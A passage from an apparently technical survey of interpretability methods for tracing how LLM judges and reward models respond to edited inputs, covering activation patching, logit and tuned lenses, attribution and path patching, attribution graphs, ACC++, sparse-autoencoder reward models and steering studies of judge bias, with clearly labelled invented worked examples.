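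Inserting activations from one run into another can also miss components entirely when the two inputs are very similar. When the edit only exchanged the two names, four heads that help detect the repeated name ranked outside the top 26. When all the names were replaced, one of those heads ranked second. Exchanging the names still leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so these heads do much the same thing in both runs.

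### When the edit changes the number of tokens

When an edit changes the token count, the tokens after it sit at different positions in the two runs, so the tester can't simply copy activations between positions with the same number. If the edit deletes the full stop, the edited run also has no matching position for the full stop's activation.

The simplest solution is to leave out pairs whose token counts differ. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged input, patches only pairs with equal token counts. *What's in a Name?* requires equal counts for both the drug name and the whole prompt, which left 168 sets of prompts. The tester can often replace a punctuation mark instead of deleting it. Replacing a full stop with a semicolon may keep the count the same, but it is a different edit and needs its own noise floor and expected result.

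Other methods keep the pairs with unequal token counts. The text-comparison program that Vasava and Jiang used matches unchanged tokens exactly, but it matches the misspelled word, which is the one under study, only approximately. If a misspelling turns two tokens into three, the extra token takes the activation of the last original token in that stretch.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches fixed landmarks in the prompt, such as section headings and option labels, exactly, and matches the positions between them proportionally. This can show which section of a prompt matters, but not which word, because a position may receive the activation of a neighbouring token.

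The tester can also add padding tokens to the shorter version until the sections line up. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) does this, but warns that padding can change the model's answer, and discards samples whose logit difference is too large after padding. For an evaluator, the tester would need to rerun both inputs after padding and confirm that the original shift remains.

None of this is necessary at the last position, because the last tokens of the two runs always correspond. Patching there shows the layers at which information about the edit arrives, but not where the judge first reacted to it.

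### What a full sweep costs

Each patch needs a new run of the model for every layer and position, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. Suppose that the fire prompt has 742 tokens and the changed number is token 650. Only the 93 positions from there to the end can matter. For a judge with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, one pair needs the following number of patched runs in one direction:

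| What the tester patches | Calculation | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the last position | 32 | 32 |
| Residual stream at each of the 93 positions | 32 × 93 | 2,976 |
| Attention and MLP outputs at each of the 93 positions | 2 × 32 × 93 | 5,952 |
| Each head, at all 93 positions together | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| Each head at each of the 93 positions | 32 × 32 × 93 | 95,232 |

At ten runs a second, sweeping the residual stream would take about five minutes, and the sweep in the last row would take more than two and a half hours. Testing 200 pairs would take 200 times as long, and inserting as well as restoring would double that. The number of runs also depends on where the edit is. If the changed number were in the article, at token 100, sweeping the residual stream would take 20,576 runs.

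A tester can avoid most of this work by starting with a coarse search. Patching the residual stream at every fourth layer, and only at the changed number and the last position, takes 16 runs per pair and shows which layers to search fully. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* instead groups positions, restoring all the changed tokens together and then all the unchanged ones, which takes two runs per layer. The software can also start each patched run at the patched layer, because everything before it is the same as in the edited run. Gradient-based approximations need far fewer runs but are somewhat less accurate.

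Vasava and Jiang restricted their search near the error to six positions, beginning with the changed token. Patching the attention and MLP outputs separately in each of 32 layers required 384 runs per pair, plus 64 for the last position. Patching their two judges on eight types of error took about 250 GPU-hours, and switching off the 1,024 heads one at a time took another 400.

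## Following the change from component to component

Activation patching shows where information about an edit sits at each layer, but not what the components passed to one another to get it there. Several other methods can trace that route, and most need far fewer runs than a full patching sweep.

### Reading intermediate ratings with the logit lens

A model normally converts its residual stream into token scores only after the last layer. It does so with the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion after every layer:

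z_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ).

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at the last position after layer ℓ, and z_ℓ is the resulting list of raw scores. The function "norm" is the rescaling that the model itself applies before W_U, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes care to apply it at every layer. For a judge, the tester needs only the rows for the tokens "1" to "5". These invented results give the logit difference between "4" and "2" for the two fire summaries:

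| After layer | Original run (12) | Edited run (21) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 26 | 1.90 | −0.60 | 2.50 |
| 32 | 2.40 | −1.10 | 3.50 |

By layer 20, the vector at the last position already holds the information about the wrong number, in a form that later layers can use but W_U can't yet decode. Restoring that position after layer 20 recovered 93% of the difference, while the lens shows a gap there of only 0.30 out of 3.50. A tester who used only the lens might wrongly conclude that the judge detects the wrong number after layer 20.

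Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found this delay in 34 of 39 open judges. For each judge, they recorded the earliest depth at which a patch reliably flipped the verdict and the earliest depth at which a lens gave the final verdict. The median was 0.585 of the way through the model for the patch and 0.906 for the lens, or roughly layers 19 and 29 in a 32-layer model. These figures are approximate because they patched at only ten depths, with few pairs per judge. When judges rated a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed only at 0.9 to 1.0 of the depth, which leaves less room for a delay.

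The lens works least well on early layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its output as informative in the final third of a network and often gibberish near the start, where the vector may hold information unrelated to the next token, such as word position. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens*, which adds a translator for each layer before applying W_U. Each translator is trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes earlier layers readable, but a translator trained to predict the final rating can also pick up anything in the vector that only correlates with that rating. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that on easy items the verdict became readable at the same depth with either lens, so the training gave no benefit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced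 a newer alternative in July 2026, the Jacobian lens, which identifies what a model is ready to put into words.

The lens can reveal a rating that leads partway through the model but is overtaken before the output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used it on letter-counting questions to find where a wrong count overtakes the right one. If a judge misses the wrong casualty figure, the tester can check whether "2" leads at some middle layer and then falls behind, which would point to a later component that overrides the detection. Finding no such lead proves little, because information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, as *PatchLens* (2026) warns.

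### What each component adds directly

Because the residual stream is a sum, the tester can apply the same reading to each component separately. If c_i is what component i adds at the last position, and u₄ and u₂ are the rows of W_U for "4" and "2", its direct contribution to the logit difference is

(u₄ − u₂) · c_i,

divided by the rescaling factor from "norm". This is *direct logit attribution*. Comparing the contributions in the two runs shows which components pushed the rating down after the edit.

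Direct attribution counts only what a component sends straight to the output. A head that copies the article's casualty figure to the last position, where a later MLP compares it with the summary's, may be essential even if it contributes nothing directly. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the components of 41 judges by direct attribution and by how much the verdict changed when they disabled each one. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.31. Direct attribution peaked around layer 30, while disabling components had its largest effect around layer 18. They estimate that 82% of the effect behind the judges' biases ran through other components, where direct attribution can't detect it.

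### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching* estimates the result of every patch at once, including the indirect effects. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output measure m changes as each number in an activation changes. Software computes gradients for the whole model in one backward pass, the same operation that developers use in training. The estimated effect of restoring an activation a is

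estimated change in m = (a_original − a_edited) · ∂m/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the edited run. The dot means that the tester multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. They are (3, 1) in the original run and (1, 2) in the edited run, so the difference is (2, −1). If the gradient of the logit difference is (1.0, −0.5), the estimate is

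2 × 1.0 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5.

The edit lowered the logit difference by 3.50, so the estimated normalised effect is 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71. If this is the activation that had an effect of 0.80 when it was actually patched, the estimate is a little low.

Each pair needs two forward runs and one backward pass, however many components the tester examines, whereas a patching sweep needs a separate run for each component. To estimate the effect of inserting edited activations instead, the tester takes the gradient in the original run and reverses the sign of the difference.

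The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the edited activation and the original one. Attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose a head divides its attention between the article's "12" and one other token, and gives "12" the share 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the gap between their scores. In the original run s is 2 and the share is 0.88. In the edited run s is −6 and the share is 0.002. The gradient at −6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated effect of raising s by 8 is an increase of 0.02 in the share. The true increase is 0.88. A tester who relied on the estimate would discard this head, even though the edit moved most of its attention from "12" to the other token.

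*Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. Averaging over s = −5, −3, −1 and 1 gives 0.111, and multiplying by 8 gives 0.89, close to the true figure. Each point requires an extra forward and backward pass.

Attribution patching tends to be less accurate for larger changes, so it usually gives a worse estimate for replacing the whole residual stream than for replacing the output of one head. Minimal pairs help only if they keep the activations close together. The safest approach is to use attribution patching as a first search, then actually patch the highest-ranked components. Patching a random sample of low-ranked components as well shows how often the search misses one that matters.

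### Path patching

Once the tester knows that two components matter, they can use *path patching* to check whether the earlier one affects the later one. Path patching restores the earlier component's output only for the later one, whereas ordinary patching restores it for every later component that reads it.

Suppose A is a head in layer 12, and B is an MLP in layer 15, both at the last position. The tester starts from the edited run and changes only what B receives:

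new input to B = edited input to B − A's edited output + A's original output.

B then computes its output from this input, and the layers after B run as usual. Every other component that reads A directly still gets A's edited output. The subtraction works because the input to B is a sum that includes A's output. These invented results show how the effect of A might divide:

| What receives A's original output | Change in logit difference | Normalised effect |
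|---|---|---|
| Every later component | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Only B | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Only the final output | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A affects the rating mostly through B and has almost no direct effect. The remaining 0.28 comes from other paths or depends on several paths changing together. Direct logit attribution would have given A a score near zero.

When the receiver is an attention head, the tester can examine A's effect on its queries, keys and values separately. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads, and the values determine what it copies from them. Restoring A's output only in the query shows whether A affects which positions the head reads, while restoring it only in the values shows whether A supplies what the head copies.

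A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, so testers don't try them all. They usually start at the output, find the components that affect it directly, and then look for the components that feed those. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 completes the "John and Mary" sentences. Attribution patching can also shorten the search. Multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at a later component's input estimates the effect of the connection between them. This variant is called *edge attribution patching*.

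### The Taylor account of prompt sensitivity

The product of a gradient and a difference is also the first term of a Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a known point. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use it to explain why prompts with the same meaning get different outputs. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two such prompts at some layer, let Δh be h₁ − h₀, and let g be the gradient of the log probability of a token y with respect to h₀. Then

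log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh.

A product of this kind can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives an upper bound:

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖.

If the bound were close to zero, the model would have to give y almost the same probability under both prompts. Liu and Chu measured the bound in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to compensate, so the bound tended to rise. They argue that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, unlike an image classifier whose layers mostly draw pictures of the same class together.

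The contrast is weaker than it looks, because some or all of the growth in distance may come from longer vectors rather than from larger differences in how the model represents the prompts. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to equal length before measuring distances, but a distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for the language models, since two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Residual-stream vectors tend to grow as layers add to them. Two vectors that stay 10 degrees apart are 1.7 units apart when their length is 10, and 70 units apart when it is 400.

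A high upper bound also doesn't mean that the difference is high. The actual first-order term is ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient g and the change Δh. If g is (1, 0) and Δh is (0, 70), the bound is 70 and the term is 0. In 3,072 dimensions, the width of Llama3.2-3B, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the bound could be about fifty times the actual term. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the first-order expansion may introduce errors.

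Two results suggest that the bound matters in practice. First, within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model is right under one template and wrong under another. Second, overwriting one prompt's hidden state with the other's and letting the model continue reduced the average gap in log probability in every model and dataset. In Qwen1.5-4B, the gap fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when the state was overwritten a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 halfway through and to 0.73 at three quarters.

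This second test is activation patching under another name. Copying one run's hidden state into another should bring their outputs closer together whatever causes the sensitivity, so the result confirms that the hidden states carry the effect of the wording. It doesn't show that the distance between the hidden states determines the size of that effect. To test that, one could shorten Δh only in directions orthogonal to the gradient and see whether the gap between the outputs still shrinks.

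The comparison of small changes is more useful to a tester choosing edits. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden states further than stray punctuation, spaces and capitals did, and paraphrases moved them least. Liu and Chu attribute this to the way misspellings break words into different tokens. Their main text and appendix contradict each other on whether replacing a token with a synonym moves the states more than shifting tokens out of alignment.

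### Attribution graphs

The methods so far identify heads and MLPs, which are often units too coarse to explain a verdict. One MLP may respond to dates, insults and casualty figures. Researchers therefore train a second network to express an activation as a combination of a few active *features* out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

Anthropic's researchers used such features in 2025 to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe many examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They first build a replacement model, in which learned features do the work of the MLPs. They then run the prompt and hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had in that run. With these fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum:

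input to feature t = Σ (activation of feature s × strength of the connection from s to t) + error.

Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph, and the error covers what the features don't reproduce. Software removes the weak arrows, and the researchers group similar features by hand. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph includes features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin.

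To trace the effect of an edit, a tester would draw one graph for each half of the minimal pair and look for arrows that differ. In the fire example, the graph for the edited summary might contain a feature for conflicting figures, with an arrow to the token "2". Such features may not be reliable, since they come from a model trained to imitate the judge.

The original kind of graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. This matters for evaluators because, to catch the wrong number, a head probably has to attend from the figure in the summary to the figure in the article. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) cites one later method that traces connections between the model's own MLP neurons, with no replacement model, and another that trains a replacement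 for the attention layers.

### ACC++

Franco and colleagues' own method, ACC++, starts from the question of why a head looks where it does. A head's score for looking from position d to position s is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and Ω is a fixed matrix for that head. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, so that the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair. The residual stream is itself a sum of what earlier components have added. The score therefore divides into many small pieces, each of which comes from one earlier component writing in one direction. Franco and colleagues call these pieces candidate signals.

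ACC++ ranks the candidate signals by integrated gradients and removes them one at a time, most important first, until the head's attention to position s falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the ones that caused the head to attend to s. ACC++ then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals, working back towards the input. It needs one forward pass and no second prompt.

On the "John and Mary" task, the graphs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B averaged 76 to 87 components and 147 to 215 connections. The previous version of the method produced 688 components and 7,086 connections for Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal based on the texts where it was strongest, and tested whether the description distinguished those texts from random ones. The descriptions did so for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M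 and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

They then traced each model on many versions of the task that it answered correctly, and grouped the resulting graphs by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's graphs fell into two groups based on which name came first. Pythia-160M's fell into many small groups based on surface wording, such as whether the sentence opened with "While" or "Then". In GPT-2 small, the same attention head delivered the answer in both groups but received different signals. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

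This matters for should-hold edits because a reworded prompt can lead a model to the same answer by a different route. An unchanged verdict therefore doesn't show that the model's internal computation stayed the same, and a route traced on one wording may not apply to another. The evidence comes from small models and a single task with very regular sentences. The grouping also depends on which signals pass the threshold, so a signal just above it for one prompt and just below it for another would make two similar graphs look more different than they are.

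Unlike the original attribution graphs, ACC++ explains attention but doesn't trace what led an MLP to produce a signal. Franco and colleagues also set the threshold by a rule of thumb and regard the descriptions of signals as only suggestive.

### Splitting a reward model's score

Reward models are easier to trace at the final step. With a linear output, r = w · h + b, the constant b cancels when the tester compares two texts:

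r_edited − r_original = w · (h_edited − h_original).

This is exact, because a linear function has no higher-order terms to ignore. But the individual numbers in h rarely mean anything on their own. If the model computes the reward from recognisable features instead, with activations z_i and weights w_i, the same step gives

r_edited − r_original = Σ w_i × (change in z_i).

The table applies this to an invented reward model that scores the fire summary on four features.

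| Invented feature | Weight | Original activation | Edited activation | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures agree with the source | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.04 |
| Contains specific numbers | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Contradicts an earlier statement | −0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.54 |
| Describes serious harm | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.06 |

The reward falls by 1.64, from 1.40 to −0.24. The first and third features account for 1.58 of the drop, which is a correct response to the contradiction. The other 0.06 comes from the higher casualty figure itself, which shouldn't affect an accuracy score.

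Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a model called SARM that works this way. They used a network called a *sparse autoencoder* to learn such features from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model. They then discarded the layers above that one, attached one weight to each feature, and trained the weights and the lower layers on human preferences. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, SARM has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any text.

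GPT-4o labelled the features based on texts that activate them. One labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one labelled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. The labels can be imprecise. For example, the texts listed for the "ethical considerations" feature include a stock closing line that invites further questions, so a tester who found that this feature had changed would need to read those texts as well as the label.

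Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Rewards rose for safe answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other texts. Since the formula guarantees that texts without the feature keep their score, the result shows that the feature was active mainly where it should be. The split didn't reduce accuracy in the largest version, which scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, against 72.5 for the best ordinary reward model in the comparison. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2.

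SARM's split is exact only because the feature layer is part of the model, so it can't explain the score of a reward model already in use. It also doesn't show why the features changed. Only the 192 strongest features stay active, so a feature can drop to zero because others became stronger than it, even if the text relevant to it hasn't changed.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examine ordinary reward models instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations three quarters of the way through models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and scored each feature by

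s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C).

Here h_i⁺ is the feature's total activation over the responses people preferred, h_i⁻ is the total over those they rejected, and C is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. A tester could use the same formula with original and edited texts in place of preferred and rejected ones.

Shi and colleagues used 32 safety features to find the training pairs that contributed most to safety. When they reversed the labels of 5% of the pairs, chosen this way, and retrained the smaller model, its safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its chat score stayed near 90. Reversing a random 5% gave a safety score of 92.8.

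The quantity s_i measures how much a feature's activation differs between two sets of texts. It ignores the feature's effect on the reward, so it can't show how a particular reward came about. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as responding to content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature was more active in the preferred responses. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals, but neither the label nor s_i can confirm that. To estimate the feature's effect on a reward, the tester can multiply the change in its activation by the gradient of the reward with respect to that activation, which is attribution patching applied to a feature.

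## What tracing inside evaluators has found

Only a few studies have traced such changes inside evaluators. Vasava and Jiang's study is the closest to the fire example. They inserted a single error into each of many news summaries and followed its effect through two judges. Others have studied flattering or damaging notes attached to an answer, changes to the description of the judge's role, and the replacement of whole documents.

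### One error in a news summary

Vasava and Jiang used eight kinds of error. Four affect the language: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a spelling mistake, and clauses or sentences in the wrong order. The other four affect the content: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, and a negation or antonym that reverses a statement. For each kind, they drew 200 pairs from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries, and repeated this with three random seeds.

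The two judges are Themis, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for judging, and Prometheus, a version of Mistral-7B. Both had to reply with only the rating, so the edit could not change the rating through written reasoning. Prometheus needed five worked examples in its prompt to reliably begin with the rating.

The table shows the route that Vasava and Jiang found, with the layers numbered from 0 to 31.

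| Step | Themis | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs process the changed word | Layers 0–5 | Layers 0–5 |
| Switching off single heads has the most effect | Layers 10–11 | Layers 10–15 |
| Attention brings the information to the last position | Layers 13–15 | Layers 14–17, with more at 19–21 and 29–30 |
| MLPs at the last position change the rating | Layers 17–18, 25–27 and 31 | Middle and late layers, with layer 31 pushing the other way |
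| The logit lens starts to show a rating | Layer 26 | Layer 25 |

The early MLPs would also process a correct replacement word, so the first row doesn't show that the judge detected an error. Attention near the changed word is more informative because its effect differed between kinds of error. With a wrong preposition, the effect spread over the next two or three tokens, as it would if the model were checking the preposition against its neighbours. With a swapped name or number, the effect stayed on the changed word, in the middle layers. Vasava and Jiang interpret this as the model looking up the correct name or number in the article. For reversed statements and three other kinds of error, attention near the error had little effect. Vasava and Jiang suggest that the model makes the comparison at the last position by reading distant words directly, but this is a conjecture because they patched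 only six positions around each error and the end of the prompt.

To find which attention heads contributed to the shift, Vasava and Jiang set the output of each of the 1,024 heads to zero in the edited run, one at a time. Switching off some heads brought the rating back towards the original, so those heads had been lowering it. Switching off others lowered it further. In Themis, 30.2% of the heads with a clear effect were in layers 10 and 11, almost five times the share expected if they were spread evenly. In Prometheus, 39.9% were in layers 10 to 15, but those six layers make up 19% of the model, so this is only about twice the even share. Vasava and Jiang conclude that these bands of heads implement the verdict. This seems too strong, because 70% of the heads with a clear effect in Themis and 60% in Prometheus are in other layers.

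They also describe the rating decision as forming at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Under the logit lens, the five rating tokens have almost no probability until about layer 22, then gain it quickly. This happens at the same depth for all eight kinds of error, mild or severe. The depth may therefore mark where the model prepares to output a digit rather than where it determines which digit.

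After that point, the ratings separate by the severity of the error. Themis tended towards 2 for swapped names and reversed statements, 4 for a wrong tense, and 3 for the rest. Prometheus tended towards 1 for swapped names and reversed statements, and 4 for most other errors. The probability of its leading rating was also lower, peaking at about 0.5 near layer 30 and then falling. This drop fits the last row of MLP results, in which the final layer of Prometheus counteracts the change made by earlier layers.

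### A second dataset and the model before judge training

Vasava and Jiang repeated the tracing on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and on Llama-3-8B, the model from which Themis was fine-tuned. The table gives the average normalised effect of restoring one MLP output at the last position.

| Model and dataset | Layers below 15 | Layers 15 and above | Rating readable at layer |
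|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, CNN/DailyMail | 0.010 | 0.151 | 26 |
| Themis, XSum | 0.007 | 0.153 | 26 |
| Prometheus, XSum | −0.003 | 0.088 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B, CNN/DailyMail | 0.056 | 0.131 | 28 |

The route barely changed with the dataset. In Themis, attention to the last position again peaked at layer 13, but in Prometheus the peak moved up to layer 16. The final MLP still raised the effect by 0.26 to 0.50 in Themis and lowered it by 0.07 to 0.15 in Prometheus.

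Most of the route also exists in Llama-3-8B without judge training, including the attention at layer 13. Fine-tuning seems to have removed most of the effect of the early MLPs at the last position and made the rating readable two layers sooner. Vasava and Jiang report that the late MLPs are equally strong in both models, at 0.131 in Llama-3-8B and 0.125 in Themis. However, the Themis figure appears to cover only swapped names. Its average over all eight kinds of error is 0.151, so fine-tuning may have strengthened the late layers somewhat. Vasava and Jiang did not trace Mistral-7B before its fine-tuning, so the comparison covers only one of the two judges.

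### Errors that the judges missed

Vasava and Jiang dropped pairs on which the rating barely changed, leaving 1,361 (28%) of the 4,800 pairs drawn for Themis on CNN/DailyMail. The route therefore describes only the minority of pairs on which the rating changed noticeably, and those pairs may differ between two models compared in this way.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Some of that success came from learning that shorter answers tend to win on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with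 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

A judge can therefore contain information about which answer is better and still print the wrong verdict. This may not explain the errors that Themis missed. Themis's task is closer to scoring single answers against a rubric, and on two sets of answers scored that way, reading the activations gave no advantage over the printed score. A classifier can also pick up information that the judge never uses.

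### Notes that should not affect the score

The errors in the summaries ought to lower a rating. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied changes that ought not to. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine and social reasoning, and had six language models answer them. They then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven surface cues, 63,000 altered answers in all, and had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10. These are the average shifts for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84:

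| Cue | Favourable version | Shift | Unfavourable version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | A note that most liked the answer | −0.46 | A note that most disliked it | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | A note naming a well-regarded group | −0.19 | A note naming an extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | An added reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
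| Revision | A note that experts revised it | +0.77 | A note that it is raw AI output | −0.57 |
| Source | The prefix "GPT-4:" | +0.01 | The prefix "GPT-2:" | −0.38 |
| Tone | More scholarly | +0.17 | More emotional | −0.07 |

Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24, and these figures exclude the two favourable cues that lowered scores. With all seven included, the rise for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.07. The prompt told the judges to reserve 7 or higher for exceptional answers, so they had room to raise their scores. Under a milder prompt, GPT-4.1's scores started higher and fell by about twice as much.

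Xu and colleagues compare each version of a note with the unmarked answer. The note about satisfied reviewers lowered scores by almost half a point, so the judge may give lower scores to answers with such notes, whatever their content. Comparing the two versions with each other removes this effect and reduces the difference for reviewers' opinions from 1.56 points to 1.10. The prefixes "GPT-4:" and "GPT-2:" are a minimal pair because they differ in a single character, and their average scores differ by 0.39.

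It is less clear than the researchers suggest that an ideal judge would ignore these cues. They had people compare altered and original answers for six of the seven cues, and the average ratings of overall quality were within 0.06 of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. But the raters saw both versions together and could tell that a note had not changed the answer, whereas a judge sees only one version. The prompt templates that Xu and colleagues print also have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges did not in fact see the question, other reviewers' opinions would be useful evidence, and a judge could reasonably give them some weight.

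### Finding a direction and steering along it

Xu and colleagues examined activations in three of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They selected pairs in which a cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, and subtracted the original run's activation at the last position from the altered run's. They then summarised these differences over many pairs as one vector v for each cue and layer. They also found a vector by training a classifier to separate the activations of original answers from those of the most strongly affected answers. The two methods gave related but not identical directions, with a cosine of 0.55 to 0.65 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

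Different judges also had related directions for the same cue. After the researchers rotated the three models' activations into a common space, the directions had cosines of 0.47 to 0.62 between models, while about 0 would be expected for random directions.

That altered and original answers have different activations is not surprising, since their texts differ. A classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, including cases in which the score had stayed the same. To test whether a direction affects the score, the researchers used *steering*, which adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at one layer and lets the later layers run as usual:

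h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength. In the fire example, v could be the average difference between runs on summaries with wrong casualty figures and runs on summaries with right ones. Adding v while the judge reads "12 people" should lower the rating, and subtracting it while the judge reads "21 people" should raise it.

Xu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B in both directions. The table shows how far scores moved when the researchers added the vector for an unfavourable cue to runs on unaltered answers. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores have to move to turn one set into the other.

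| Unfavourable cue | Cue in the text | Its own vector | Vectors of other cues | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random vectors of the same length had much less effect, so the shifts were not just a result of disturbing the model. For the six cues tested, each cue's own vector moved scores about 6 to 11 times as far as the average random vector. According to the paper's main text, the difference was at least tenfold, but only the vector for reviewers' opinions had an effect that large.

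Subtracting the vector during runs on altered answers closed 52% to 62% of the gap to the original scores for the three cues reported. This restored the scores only partially, although Xu and colleagues say it restored them to near their original level.

Steering moved scores about twice as far as the cue itself did because the researchers searched for the largest effect. They increased α as far as they could while keeping at least 93% of replies readable and the ranking of the answers at least as close to the original as it was with the cue in the text. For reviewers' opinions, the ranking's correlation with the original still fell to 0.58. Steering this strong shows how far a direction can move the score, but not how far the judge's activations move along it without steering. The researchers also added the vector for reviewers' opinions at layer 31, right at the end of the model, where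 adding a vector changes the token scores almost directly. Its effect there therefore reveals little about how the judge got from the note to a lower score.

Vectors for other cues had more effect than a random vector but less than the cue's own. Xu and colleagues conclude that each direction has a part shared with other cues and a part of its own. The shared part might have nothing to do with bias. The researchers fitted the vectors on pairs whose scores had fallen by at least two points, so the vectors would also have captured any activity that accompanies a low score. A vector fitted on answers that lost points for real mistakes would help to separate that activity from bias.

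Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to move scores. Showing that a cue normally changes scores through that direction would require path patching or a similar test.

### Predicting which scores will fall

The directions can help predict when a cue will mislead the judge, which may make them useful in practice. Xu and colleagues measured how far each activation lies along two of the directions at every layer, and used these measurements to train a simple linear model to predict whether an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. They trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on three others. Its AUC was 0.82, meaning that, given a randomly chosen score that fell and another that held, it would rank the one that fell as riskier 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text, with no training on this judge, had an AUC of 0.63,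 where 0.5 is guessing.

The result didn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks, since five other sets of three gave results within about 0.025 of it. A more complex predictor did better on familiar benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.93 during development, but its AUC fell to 0.75 on unseen ones.

The test questions were new, but the seven cues were the same as in training. A predictor could therefore improve considerably just by recognising the cue, because a note about dissatisfied reviewers has a far larger effect than an emotional tone. The predictor may perform much worse on a kind of cue it has never encountered.

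### Steering and switching off parts of other judges

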